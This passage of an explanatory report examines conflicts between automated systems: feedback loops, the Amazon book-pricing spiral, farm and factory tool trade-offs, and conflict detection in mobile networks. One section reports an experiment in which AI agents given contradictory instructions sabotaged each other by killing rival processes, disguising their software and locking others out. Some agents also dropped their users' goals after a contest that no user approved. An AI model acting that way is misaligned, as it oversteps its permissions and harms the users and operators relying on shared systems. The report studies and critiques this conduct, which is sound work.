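In the server farm, each program's response at least pushed waiting times back towards the target. Other pairs of programs push a value further from its target with each response. Abdelzaher describes a web server with the same kind of speed program and an admission program, which turns requests away when waiting times grow. If the server is underused, the speed program slows the processor. Replies then take longer, so the admission program accepts fewer requests. This leaves the server even less busy, so the speed program slows it again. The server could end up at its lowest speed, turning away requests it has ample capacity to serve.

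Abdelzaher uses a sign test to find such loops before anyone runs the programs together. An engineer draws an arrow for each effect and marks it + if the two quantities move in the same direction and − if they move in opposite directions. Multiplying the signs around a loop shows whether it corrects a change or reinforces it:

| Loop | Signs | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Admission program alone: waiting time → requests accepted → load → waiting time | −, +, + | − (corrects) |
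| Speed program alone: load → processor speed → load | +, − | − (corrects) |
| Both together: waiting time → requests accepted → load → processor speed → waiting time | −, +, +, − | + (reinforces) |

The third loop exists only when both programs are running, so testing each one separately cannot reveal it. The diagram shows the direction of each effect but not its size, so it cannot show whether a reinforcing loop is weak enough to die out. Although the two energy savers have no reinforcing loop in this diagram, Abdelzaher still classes them as potentially unstable because both act on the same waiting time.

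In *Performance composability*, a dissertation that Abdelzaher supervised, Heo (2011) calls these loops "vicious cycles" and points out that they can degrade a system even when no component has failed. Heo also claims that separate optimisations generally do not combine well. A few scenarios on an 18-machine testbed are thin evidence for such a broad claim, and Elnozahy's results show that at least one pair can combine well when the two are coordinated.

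In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology book above $23 million. A researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory wanted a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, which was out of print. Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) records that Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95. The prices were higher the next day, and Eisen began to track them.

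The two sellers of new copies, profnath and bordeebook, were each setting a price from the other's, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011) gives the multipliers that Eisen worked out:

- profnath's price = 0.9983 × bordeebook's price
- bordeebook's price = 1.27059 × profnath's price

Each pricing rule can make sense on its own. A seller who undercuts a rival by a fraction of a percent will get most of the sales. A seller who charges 27% more may not own a copy, and may plan to buy the rival's if an order comes in.

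Together they have no stable price. When profnath's program updates, it multiplies bordeebook's price by 0.9983, and bordeebook's program then multiplies the result by 1.27059. One full round therefore multiplies bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.268. After n rounds:

price = starting price × 1.268ⁿ

The price grew exponentially, by nearly 27% a round, and doubled about every three rounds. Starting from $2,198,177.95, five rounds give about $7.2 million and ten give about $23.7 million. Eisen watched the price from 8 April until it peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, so the programs evidently completed one round a day. At that rate, a book priced at $100 would have taken six weeks to reach $2.2 million, and neither seller seems to have checked the price during that time.

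Prices grow if the product of the sellers' multipliers is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1, just as q determined the outcome for the two heaters. If both sellers had used profnath's rule, the product would have been 0.9966 and the price would have halved about every 200 rounds. This decline would have been harder to notice than a $23 million book, and worse for the sellers, because customers buy underpriced books.

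The loop ended when profnath noticed and cut the price. AskWoody's *The Making of a Fly* reports that profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's then became $134.97, which is 1.27059 times as much. Bordeebook's program was evidently still following its rule, which did no harm while profnath's price stayed fixed. Eisen (2011), in *$1,730,045.91 (+$3.99 shipping)*, observed that the sellers' algorithms had no "built-in sanity check" on their prices. A price ceiling in either program would have stopped the growth, and so would a rule that accounted for the used copies listed at $35.54 on the same page.

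The sellers were competitors, so nobody was responsible for both programs. A company that runs both systems can at least check for a loop like this before it starts.

### Agents that sabotage each other

Language-model agents have a much wider choice of actions than the pricing programs, which could change only a price, and they can act against one another. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested what happens when such agents receive contradictory instructions.

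In each run, three copies of the same Claude model were each told to rewrite the same Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, in a different programming language. Each agent worked from its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all three could reach the backend on a fourth. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic watched each run for four hours and did 120 runs with each of several models.

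The three goals were incompatible because no finished backend could satisfy more than one agent. With every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and did not at first suspect that someone had given contradictory orders. They began to sabotage the others' work and protect their own by shutting down rival programs, disguising their own software and locking other agents out of the shared machine.

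An agent that sees its work disappear has to guess why. Another agent with different instructions would leave much the same traces as a hostile intruder. If the agent guesses that the cause is hostile and takes countermeasures, it gives the other agents better evidence of hostility than it had itself, and their response appears to confirm its guess. The resulting escalation resembles a runaway feedback loop, except that the agents also invent new kinds of action.

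Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

| Ending | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent settled the matter by locking the others out |
| Passivity | All agents but one gave up |
| Truce | All agents agreed on a way to end the conflict, such as standing down |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on when the run ended |

With Claude Mythos 5, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or did not settle, and each model left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

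In the episodes that ended well, agents worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions. Many left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead agreed to settle the conflict with a contest between the languages.

The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended. Mythos-class agents often locked the others out first, and only later reversed this and made peace. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can use force sooner. On a system with real customers, even a brief lockout might do lasting damage.

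A truce also leaves the original problem unsolved, because at least two of the three instructions must go unfulfilled and someone has to decide which. Agents that asked for a human returned that decision to the people who could make it. If the agents held a contest instead, the losers gave up their users' instructions because of a result that no user had agreed to accept.

### From the experiment to working systems

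The set-up was artificial, but Anthropic based it on behaviour it had seen in real deployments. The conditions were also fairly ordinary, since departments do issue instructions without checking them against each other's, and the agents worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The experiment is good evidence that current models can respond to an accidental conflict with sabotage, even when no one has told them to compete.

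Anthropic's test is much stronger evidence that agents with conflicting instructions can interfere with each other than of how often they will. Anthropic does not say how many incidents inspired it. A run of 120 episodes measures the result of one arrangement quite precisely, but that arrangement combined several unfavourable conditions. The instructions contradicted one another completely, the agents were not told about each other, and they had enough control over the shared machine to shut each other out. A company that withheld that control would prevent the most damaging actions, though the agents could still overwrite each other's work.

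Using identical agents could bias the result in either direction. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices. In an early version of another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a new code branch exactly the same name. Three copies of Mythos 5 may reach a truce easily because all three are inclined to offer one. Every agent must agree to a truce, so a single agent built on a model less likely to compromise might prevent it. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its own did, since they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models.

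Two of the company's other experiments suggest that when agents get in each other's way, they waste effort more often than they fight. In one, groups of agents spent 12 hours building a computer game together, using a shared forum and code repository. In the runs with 80 agents, those using Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 code changes and those using Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few of these made it into the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model, had far fewer conflicts, mainly because each agent kept to its own files.

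In the other experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They used programs that sent it requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Each agent was only trying to get its own jobs done, but its requests left less room for everyone's. This happened without any agent having orders that contradicted another's or needing to see the others as enemies.

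## Production tools against environmental tools on farms and in factories

On farms and in factories, conflicts between tools usually come from the physical process. A profit tool and a pollution tool recommend different amounts of fertiliser because of how plants take up nitrogen, and different furnace settings because of how fuel burns. Their recommendations differ less where a farm or factory wastes a lot, since cutting waste serves both goals.

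### How nitrogen sets yield against pollution

The first nitrogen applied to wheat and maize greatly increases the harvest, but once the plants have enough, another kilogram adds almost no grain. Much of the excess stays in the soil, where rain can wash it out as nitrate (*leaching*) and microbes can turn it into nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture*, report that more than half of the nitrogen farmers apply typically escapes.

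*Climate change impacts on crop yield, soil water balance and nitrate leaching* simulated wheat at Swift Current in Saskatchewan, Canada. Yield roughly doubled as the nitrogen rate rose from 0 to 100 kg per hectare. Nitrate leaching averaged 8–13 kg per hectare at nitrogen rates up to 50 kg, then rose to 16–21 kg as the rate approached 100 kg. The best yields needed 80–100 kg of nitrogen, which could add 5–8 kg of leaching compared with the baseline rate of 50 kg.

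Another simulation, *The landscape model*, used an optimiser to set the amount and timing of a single application and traced the Pareto front between yield, leaching and nitrous oxide. Near the maximum yield, both kinds of pollution rose substantially for very little extra grain. Leaching and nitrous oxide rose and fell together over most of the range, but leaching increased as nitrous oxide approached its minimum. Two environmental tools can therefore conflict with each other as well as with a production tool.

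A profit tool already recommends less nitrogen than the maximum yield requires, stopping at the rate where the income from a little more grain equals the cost of the nitrogen that produces it. *A new perspective when examining maize fertilizer nitrogen use efficiency, incrementally* reports that this rate averaged 127 kg per hectare across three sets of maize trials. Within each set, the best rates differed by 110 to 202 kg per hectare, so a tool that recommended the average everywhere would often be badly wrong.

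### A worked example from measured maize yields

In the field trial described in *Effects of Different Nitrogen Fertilizer Rates on Spring Maize Yield*, maize received six nitrogen rates from 0 to 300 kg per hectare. In 2023, the yield was 31% higher at 75 kg than with no nitrogen, 51% higher at 150, 57% at 180, 62% at 225 and 57% at 300. The researchers fitted a straight line that meets a plateau of 11,751 kg of grain at 178.2 kg of nitrogen. Together these figures imply the following curve, where N is the nitrogen rate and Y is the yield, both in kg per hectare:

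Y = 7,581 + 23.4N up to N = 178.2, and Y = 11,751 above that

If a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 6 kg of grain (Wang and colleagues used a range of 3 to 12 kg for British wheat), each kilogram up to 178 kg more than covers its cost, because it adds 23.4 kg of grain. Above 178 kg, extra nitrogen adds no grain, so a tool that maximizes profit recommends 178 kg.

An environmental tool might set a cap 25 kg lower. *Fertilizing Nature* cites a calculation that cutting maize fertiliser by this much below the most profitable rate would reduce greenhouse gas emissions. On the published curve, the cap would reduce the harvest by 585 kg of grain.

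Real yields seldom turn a sharp corner, however, and a smooth curve fits the six results more closely:

Y = 7,343 + 37.5N − 0.0777N²

On this curve, each kilogram of nitrogen produces slightly less grain than the one before. The extra grain falls to 6 kg at a rate of 203, which becomes the most profitable rate. The same cap then has a much smaller cost:

| Per hectare | Line and plateau | Smooth curve |
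|---|---|---|
| Most profitable rate | 178 kg | 203 kg |
| Yield at that rate | 11,750 kg | 11,750 kg |
| Rate under the cap | 153 kg | 178 kg |
| Yield under the cap | 11,165 kg | 11,550 kg |
| Yield given up | 585 kg (5.0%) | 200 kg (1.7%) |
| Value of nitrogen saved, in grain | 150 kg | 150 kg |
| Profit given up, in grain | 435 kg | 50 kg |

On the smooth curve, the last 25 kg of nitrogen earn barely more than they cost, so the farm loses little by leaving them out. A deeper cut would cost more per kilogram, because each kilogram removed would have produced more grain than the one removed before it.

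The 178 kg rate appears in both columns, as the profit tool's choice on one curve and the environmental tool's choice on the other. Two tools could therefore differ by 25 kg because their developers fitted different curves. Wang and colleagues cite research in which tools of similar accuracy recommended different rates, and explain that a small error in the slope near the optimum can change the recommended rate by tens of kilograms. The maize trial's second season was less regular, with a higher yield at 180 kg than at either 150 or 225 kg, so neither curve should be treated as very precise.

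### When irrigation washes out fertiliser

An irrigation tool and a fertiliser tool set different control parameters, but they can still conflict because water draining from the soil carries nitrate away. Suppose a field's soil can absorb 20 mm of water before it starts to drain, and each millimetre that drains takes 0.4 kg of nitrogen per hectare with it (the figures are invented). A 20 mm rainstorm would wash out nothing. If the irrigation tool has just added 15 mm, the same storm causes 15 mm to drain, which removes 6 kg of nitrogen per hectare. A fertiliser tool that measures soil nitrogen would then recommend replacing the lost nitrogen. Soil moisture has stayed within the irrigation tool's range throughout, so that tool's own indicator shows no problem.

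Agronomists know this link well, so the conflict is indirect. But if a farm's two suppliers have never compared their products, the conflict is in practice implicit.

*Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control* (Liu, Choi and Liu, 2025) surveys research on automated farm controllers. Seven of the controllers it lists manage nitrogen or irrigation outside greenhouses. Three set only nitrogen, three set only water and one sets both. Reducing leaching is a goal of the combined controller and one of the nitrogen controllers, but of none of the three irrigation controllers. The irrigation controllers use soil moisture, and one also uses temperature, so they have no measurement of the nitrogen they might be washing away.

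Choosing nitrogen rate, plant density and irrigation level together can reduce pollution. In a two-year maize experiment in one of China's irrigated oases, Asibi, Yin and colleagues (2022) varied all three and found that a suitable combination reduced both ammonia emissions and nitrate leaching (*Optimized nitrogen rate, plant density, and irrigation level reduced ammonia emission*).

### Factory schedules, furnaces and sorting lines

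Factories often face a trade-off over machine speed like the one farms face over nitrogen. Running a machine faster finishes the work sooner but usually takes more energy per item. Researchers study this as a scheduling problem with two objectives, total energy use and *makespan* (the time from the start of the first job to the end of the last).

Some of the energy can be saved without any delay. Suppose a product needs two parts, made on separate machines. At full speed part A takes 4 hours and part B takes 2, and B's machine draws 20 kilowatts. Part B would only wait for A, so its machine can run at half speed. If halving the speed cuts the power to a quarter, B uses 5 kilowatts for 4 hours, or 20 kilowatt-hours instead of 40, and the product is ready at the same time. To save more, the factory must slow A as well, and then the product is late. (These figures are invented too.)

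Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Multi-agent cooperative multi-network group framework*, describe three ways to save energy or its cost, each with its own side effects:

| Method | Possible conflict |
|---|---|
| Switch idle machines off | Frequent switching wears the machines |
| Move work to hours when electricity is cheap | Those hours may not suit production or maintenance |
| Run machines more slowly | Work on the longest chain of jobs finishes later |

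Moving work to hours when electricity is cheap can cut the bill without cutting energy use. A tool that minimises carbon emissions might schedule the work for different hours, because the cheapest electricity is not always the cleanest.

Zhang and colleagues trained a group of cooperating agents to assign jobs to factories and machines and to set machine speeds. On 69 benchmark problems, the agents found better combinations of makespan and energy use than seven other methods. The factories were simulated, and the agents learned both objectives together. The result is good evidence that schedulers face a trade-off, but the study did not measure what a real plant would lose by running an output scheduler beside a separate energy tool.

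Combustion involves a similar trade-off. A furnace needs more air than the theoretical minimum to burn all its fuel. Too much air wastes energy, because the furnace heats it and sends it up the chimney, so an efficiency tool reduces the excess. With less oxygen available, many conventional boilers also produce less nitrogen oxides, pollutants that form when nitrogen and oxygen combine in a hot flame, so up to this point the efficiency and environmental goals are compatible.

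The efficiency tool and the pollution tool conflict when the efficiency tool raises the flame temperature, for example by using exhaust heat to warm the incoming air. This saves fuel, but nitrogen oxides form much faster in a hotter flame. A pollution tool would cool the flame, perhaps by sending some exhaust gas back through it, which takes fan power and can make the fuel burn less completely. The conflict is direct if both tools control the same dampers. How much efficiency a plant must give up to reduce nitrogen oxides depends on its burner and fuel, so an operator has to measure the tradeoff for each installation.

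In waste sorting, a customer's choice of objective can decide the result. For *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) interviewed an expert from a company that makes sorting robots. Some of its customers want the most waste sorted per hour, subject to minimum levels of recovery and purity, while others want to recover as much recyclable material as possible. A second expert explained that a line that sorts too fast for its accuracy produces a lower-grade product and may miss some items. The report draws on only two interviews about waste, so it illustrates this trade-off without establishing how many plants handle it badly.

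### Few records of tools actually clashing

These farm and factory studies all concern goals that trade off, but none ran two separately built tools together on the same field or production line and compared the result with running each alone, as Brach del Prever and colleagues did on their mobile network. The irrigation case is a plausible prediction from known soil physics and the design of published controllers, and the furnace case is a similar prediction.

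A clash would also be hard to notice on a farm. A network experiment can be repeated within minutes, but a wheat field gives one harvest a year, and the weather is different every time. Liu, Choi and Liu point out that the effects of a farm controller's decision may take months to appear. If a field loses nitrogen in a wet spring, the grower will probably attribute the loss to the rain, even if a clash between the tools contributed to it.

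Few farms may have had the chance to see a clash between the two kinds of tool. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, only 27% of American farms and ranches used precision agriculture in the year to June 2023. The term covers any use of detailed data to adjust how crops or animals are treated, including simple yield maps, so the share of farms running a production tool alongside a separate environmental one must be smaller. The lack of recorded clashes is therefore weak evidence that the tools work together without conflict.

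### Wheat trials in which less nitrogen cost little or no yield

Some of the apparent conflict between profit and the environment disappears when a farm has been applying more nitrogen than its crop can use. Wang and colleagues tested this in English winter wheat over three seasons. At sowing, their model predicts how a field's yield will respond to nitrogen and recommends the most profitable rate. The profit formula includes the value of the grain and the cost of the nitrogen, but not pollution.

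In 2024–25 they compared the model's recommendation with standard practice, a programme set by farming experts, at five sites. Two were commercially run trials with four plots per treatment, and three were at Harper Adams University with six. At the commercial trials they also grew strips of wheat at seven fixed nitrogen rates, to find where the yield levelled off. In 2025–26 they repeated the comparison at the commercial trials, on different fields, after adding a language-model agent that adjusted the plan during the season. The results at the two commercial trials were:

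| Trial | Nitrogen, compared with standard practice | Yield in tonnes per hectare, tool and standard | Grain protein, tool and standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, 2024–25 | 38% less | 7.16 and 7.52 | 14.1% and 14.9% |
| C2, 2024–25 | 18% less | 10.91 and 11.00 | 11.5% and 12.2% |
| C1, 2025–26 | 24% less | 6.28 and 6.14 | 12.9% and 13.3% |
| C2, 2025–26 | 13% less | 6.72 and 6.90 | 14.2% and 13.9% |

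Neither these differences in yield nor those at the university were statistically significant. Across both seasons the tool used 21% less nitrogen on average. At C1 in 2024–25, the yield levelled off at about 150 kg of nitrogen per hectare, while standard practice applied 320 and the tool 197. The profit tool and an environmental tool would both have recommended most of that cut, and their recommendations could have differed only over the last 50 kg or so.

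With so few plots, a real loss of yield could have gone undetected, and Wang and colleagues did not formally test whether the yields were equivalent. But even if the whole difference at C1 in 2024–25 was real, the farm lost 360 kg of grain and saved 123 kg of nitrogen. The nitrogen saved would be worth more than the grain lost if a kilogram of nitrogen costs more than 2.9 kg of grain, and the lowest price they considered was higher than that.

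Grain protein is a third goal. It rises with nitrogen, and bread millers typically require 13%. In 2024–25 protein was lower under the tool than under standard practice at all five sites, significantly so at four. No site lost its milling quality as a result, because only C1 was above 13% under standard practice, and it was also above 13% under the tool. A formula that values only the quantity of grain can still lead a farm to miss the millers' premium. In 2025–26 the adjusted plans kept a late dose of nitrogen, partly to protect protein, and the difference from standard practice was no longer significant. At C1, however, average protein was just below 13% under the tool and just above it under standard practice.

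The agent, built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, used the grower's account of late machinery, wet fields or a smaller budget to propose new doses. It could not exceed the total set at sowing, and an agronomist reviewed every proposal. Growers' statements led to 18 proposed changes across two farms and the two trials. In one proposal, the agent treated wheat grown for bread as if it were animal-feed wheat, which needs no particular protein level. The agronomist reversed the change the same day.

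The trials provide good evidence that growers can waste less nitrogen, but much weaker evidence that they pollute less. The team measured nitrous oxide at the three university sites in only one season and found no significant difference. Two sites emitted slightly less under the tool, but the third emitted 61.5 milligrams of nitrogen per square metre as nitrous oxide, compared with 38.7 under standard practice. The readings varied so widely between plots that Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about emissions. They do not report leaching.

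A profit tool does not always save nitrogen. In 2023–24, an earlier version of the model recommended 212 kg of nitrogen where standard practice used 180 kg, and the extra nitrogen produced no more grain.

Research in China also points to widespread waste. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Crop production kept stable and sustainable with the decrease of nitrogen rate*, observe that farmers on the North China Plain usually apply too much nitrogen in pursuit of the highest yield. Their eight-year experiment kept production stable with less nitrogen. In a simulation summarised in *Optimal Fertilizer Application Reduced Nitrogen Leaching and Maintained High Yield*, any rate from 150 to 240 kg per hectare could keep maize yields high and leaching below 18.4 kg per hectare. Within that range, a tool managing yield and a tool managing leaching would have compatible goals if both had sensible tolerances.

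### The dispute over precision agriculture

Critics doubt that farms will use such tools mainly to pollute less. In a September 2025 report, the HEAL Food Alliance, a US coalition of food and farming groups, called precision agriculture a costly distraction from proven climate solutions. One of the report's main arguments, according to Inside Climate News' *The Farming Industry Has Embraced ‘Precision Agriculture’ and AI*, is that fertiliser and pesticide use has gone up since precision agriculture began. In Food Tank's *New HEAL Report Calls Precision Agriculture a Distraction* (2026), HEAL's Celize Christy says the model puts "efficiency over equity". IPES-Food, an international panel of food researchers, said in a February 2026 report that alliances between technology and farming companies favour large single-crop farms, which tend to need more fertiliser and machinery.

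The rise in total fertiliser use is weak evidence against the tools, because most American farms don't use them and total use also depends on how much land farmers plant and what they grow. The critics have a stronger argument when they ask what a grower does with the savings. Wuepper, Möhring and colleagues, in *From technological fixes to systemic change*, support smart farming but warn that its sustainability is "not guaranteed". Farmers may apply chemicals more precisely but also use more of them if that raises short-term profit. An agricultural expert interviewed by Schön and colleagues similarly feared that AI could lead to overproduction, since cheaper production encourages more of it.

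Equipment makers reply with efficiency figures. According to a study by their American trade association, AEM, and the consultancy Kearney, precision agriculture has raised crop productivity by 5% and cut fertiliser use by 8%, herbicide use by 9% and water use by 5%. Solutions from the Land's *New HEAL Alliance Report offers a 20th Century View of Precision Agriculture* (2025), a farm group's answer to HEAL, cites a John Deere sprayer that targets weeds and saved an estimated 8 million gallons of herbicide mix on more than a million acres in 2024. The group also rejects the claim that the tools suit only large farms.

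In *Precision Ag Pays Off*, however, AEM's Austin Gellings says, "It's not always about a reduction in inputs", and points instead to crop produced per pound of fertiliser. This ratio has the weakness that McKean found in targets destroyed per dollar, because it can improve while the total gets worse. Runoff into a river depends on the total fertiliser used, and if the 8% saving applies to every hectare, a 9% increase in the area planted would cancel it.

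*Reviewing the evidence on precision agriculture and environmental sustainability* (2026), an independent review, examined 444 academic publications and found only 54 with evidence from field trials or models. Of those, 45 showed an environmental benefit, most often lower fertiliser use on grain farms that varied the rate across a field. Critics can fairly say that few publications test vendors' environmental claims, though most of those that do support them. But the review counts lower fertiliser use as a benefit in itself, and in the English wheat trials a clear reduction in nitrogen came with no detectable change in nitrous oxide.

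The argument also affects public spending. Inside Climate News reports that a draft US Farm Bill released in February 2026 would let precision agriculture qualify as conservation, with the government paying up to 90% of a farmer's costs. A subsidy for buying a tool doesn't depend on the tool's objective, so it could pay for one that maximises yield as readily as one that limits leaching.

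## Finding conflicts and judging whether they matter

A conflict between two farm tools can go unnoticed for a whole season, but an operator can look for likely conflicts before any system runs. The usual method is to list what each system reads and sets, draw the links as a graph, and look for places where links from different systems meet.

### Drawing the graph

A conflict graph has arrows from each system to the parameters it sets, and from each parameter to the indicators and other parameters it affects. The irrigation and fertiliser tools give a small example:

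| System | Sets | Reads |
|---|---|---|
| Irrigation tool | Water applied | Soil moisture |
| Fertiliser tool | Nitrogen rate | Soil nitrogen |

A parameter with arrows from two systems marks a direct conflict. An indicator that depends on parameters from two systems marks a possible indirect conflict, and so does an arrow from one system's parameter to another's. If the farm records only that water affects moisture and fertiliser affects nitrogen, the graph splits in two and shows no conflict. The graph shows the conflict only when somebody adds an arrow from water to soil nitrogen.

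Direct conflicts are easy to find because there is usually a record of which parameters each system controls. In Open RAN, each application's developer supplies a manifest listing the parameters the application can control. *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN* (Santos, Zolghadr and colleagues, 2026) adds that applications must request access before they change a parameter or read an indicator. There is no similar list of which parameters affect which indicators, and some of these effects occur only under particular conditions.

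Wadud and colleagues use the graph while the network is running. A monitor compares every indicator with its target. When one falls short, a detector looks up the parameter that changed most recently, then the applications and indicators linked to it. If no recorded link explains the drop, the detector can classify the conflict as implicit. This can reveal a link missing from the graph, but only after an indicator has fallen short. The latest change also may not be the cause if an earlier one took several seconds to have an effect.

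The graph also grows quickly. Wadud and colleagues estimate that 20 applications with 5 shared parameters produce about 10,000 entries to check in every control interval. That figure counts each pair of applications twice and includes each application paired with itself. Counting only distinct pairs leaves 190 pairs of applications with 25 pairs of parameters each, or 4,750 entries. A computer can check either number quickly, but finding out what belongs in each entry is much harder.

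Even a complete graph shows where conflict is possible but not whether it would do any harm.

### Scoring conflicts before deployment

PACIFISTA, a framework by Brach del Prever and colleagues, estimates how serious each possible conflict is. It runs each application in a sandbox, a test environment that imitates the real network, and logs the settings the application chooses and the resulting indicators. It repeats this for each set of conditions the operator cares about, such as a certain number of phones and amount of traffic.

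The log becomes a statistical profile with one curve per variable. Each curve shows the share of samples at or below each value. The researchers collected at least 3,000 samples per application for each group of customers. On a scale from 0 to 1, a profile built from 3,000 samples differed by less than 0.02 from one built from more than 60,000.

PACIFISTA compares two applications' curves in two ways. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between them. The integral distance takes the area between them, divides it by the width of the scale, and takes the square root. Suppose application X always allocates 20 blocks, Y always 25 and Z always 45, on a scale from 0 to 50. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from X is 1 for both Y and Z, so it shows that the applications differ but not by how much. The integral distance from X is √(5/50), or 0.32, for Y and √(25/50), or 0.71,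 for Z.

The severity score averages the integral distances for the indicators that matter to the operator, who can give some more weight than others. In the main experiment these were throughput and the amount of data waiting to be sent. The applications were the simple random ones described earlier, so "similar goals" here means similar average allocations:

| Pair | Distance, data waiting | Distance, throughput | Severity | Throughput lost when run together |
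|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar goals | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 16.4% |
| Opposed goals | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 31.8% |

The researchers put the second loss at up to 30% in their summary, but they also put the same pair's loss at about half. The score is therefore more useful for ranking pairs than for forecasting a loss.

The operator then sets a tolerance. PACIFISTA first admits every application that conflicts with no other. It takes the rest in order of priority and admits each one only if its severity with every application already admitted is within the tolerance. These are the published scores for five applications, here labelled A to E:

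| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| B | | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| C | | | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| D | | | | 0.00 |

If the priorities run from A to E, a tolerance of 0.25 admits only A and B, while a tolerance of 0.5 admits everything except E. The operator can rerun the procedure when a new application arrives, and can remove a running one to make room for it.

The score of 0.00 for D and E is almost certainly a mistake. It would mean that their indicators had identical profiles, so both should have the same score with A, but those scores are 0.33 and 0.59. If E had the highest priority, D would be admitted alongside it at any tolerance because of this score.

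A more basic limitation is that the score compares how the applications behave when each runs alone, so it misses any loop that exists only when both are running, like the one between the web server's speed program and its admission program. Two applications with nearly identical profiles could still destabilise each other.

### Predicting what a pair will do together

Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, use the same profiles to predict the indicators themselves. When two applications set one parameter, the most recent command is the one in force. An application that acts more often therefore controls the parameter for more of the time. If application i acts every τᵢ seconds, its weight is:

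wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / (sum of 1/τ for all the applications)

The predicted curve is the weighted average of the curves from the separate runs. Suppose an energy application acts every 2 seconds and a throughput application every 10. Their weights are 5/6 and 1/6. If throughput is below 1 megabit per second in 30% of samples with the energy application alone and in 6% with the throughput application alone, the prediction for the pair is 5/6 × 30% + 1/6 × 6% = 26%. (The percentages are invented.)

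Timing can make these weights inaccurate. If both applications act once a second but one always acts just after the other, the later command stays active for nearly the whole second. The researchers suggest replacing the nominal interval with the time each command actually remains active.

They tested the method on an emulated network with three phones. The energy application lowered the allocation by 3 blocks at a time and the throughput application raised it by 3. The table gives the largest gap between the predicted and measured curves:

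| Interval between actions | Error, blocks | Error, throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Both 1 s | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Energy 2 s, throughput 10 s | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Energy 10 s, throughput 2 s | 0.29 | 0.08 |

The throughput predictions are less accurate than they look. The two applications' own throughput curves were only 0.34 apart, and the errors were between a quarter and a half of that difference. The prediction for blocks was the worst because the applications interacted. The energy application moves in small steps and leaves customers enough capacity for their requests, so when it ran alongside a competing application, it seldom reached the low allocations it had reached alone.

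The method assumes that each application makes the same kinds of decisions when the other is present, and Brach del Prever and colleagues warn that it may be less accurate when the two respond strongly to each other. Because it takes a weighted average of separate runs, it cannot predict a value that neither run produced. It could not have predicted a $23 million book from the two sellers' separate price records, because each seller would have charged a steady price against a fixed rival price.

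### Learning the missing links from data

Researchers have tried to use software to fill in the graph's unrecorded links. Santos and colleagues divide the task into three stages: scoring how strongly each parameter relates to each indicator, determining which scores are high enough to count as links, and searching the finished graph for conflicts.

To produce the scores, Santos and colleagues train two small neural networks, one for parameters and one for indicators. Each network turns a variable's data into a list of 16 numbers, and the score measures how closely two lists align. Earlier methods kept every score above a manually chosen threshold. Their method instead uses a function called sparsemax, which weighs the scores against each other and sets the weak ones to exactly zero.

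With a fixed threshold, their networks needed a median of 25 passes through the data to reconstruct the graph perfectly, compared with 49 for an earlier and more complex neural network. Sparsemax reduced the median to 8. The experiment shows that the method learns known links quickly, but the data were synthetic, with 4 applications, 7 parameters and 4 indicators. Training also used a table of the correct links between parameters and indicators, which an operator looking for hidden links does not have.

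Sharma and colleagues' method does not need a table of answers. They simulated one base station and one phone 1,000 times, choosing transmit power, bandwidth, number of blocks and number of antennas at random. They trained a model to predict three indicators from these settings, then scored each setting's importance using SHAP, a technique that divides each prediction among the inputs. They drew a causal graph with arrows from the most important settings to the indicators. In a separate statistical step, they estimated how much an indicator changes when a setting rises by one unit.

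The clearest conflict concerned spectral efficiency, the amount of data carried per unit of bandwidth. One extra decibel of transmit power raised it by 0.0025 on average, and one extra megahertz of bandwidth lowered it by 0.0032. If one application added 10 megahertz, it would cancel the gain from another application adding about 13 decibels of power.

The graph built from the same data has no arrow from bandwidth to throughput, a link that engineers would expect. The arrow is missing because bandwidth scored 0.016 for its importance to throughput, compared with 0.547 for transmit power. Sharma and colleagues explain that transmit power had a much larger effect than the other settings in their simulated data, which masked the importance of bandwidth. An operator who relied on this graph would miss a conflict between a bandwidth application and a throughput application.

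Importance scores also measure association, which does not always mean influence. Suppose an application turns on more antennas whenever a cell is busy. Throughput per customer falls at busy times, so a model may link extra antennas to slow downloads even if the antennas help. Sharma and colleagues reduce this risk by adjusting for other settings that affect both of the variables being compared, but they can adjust only for causes they have measured and included.

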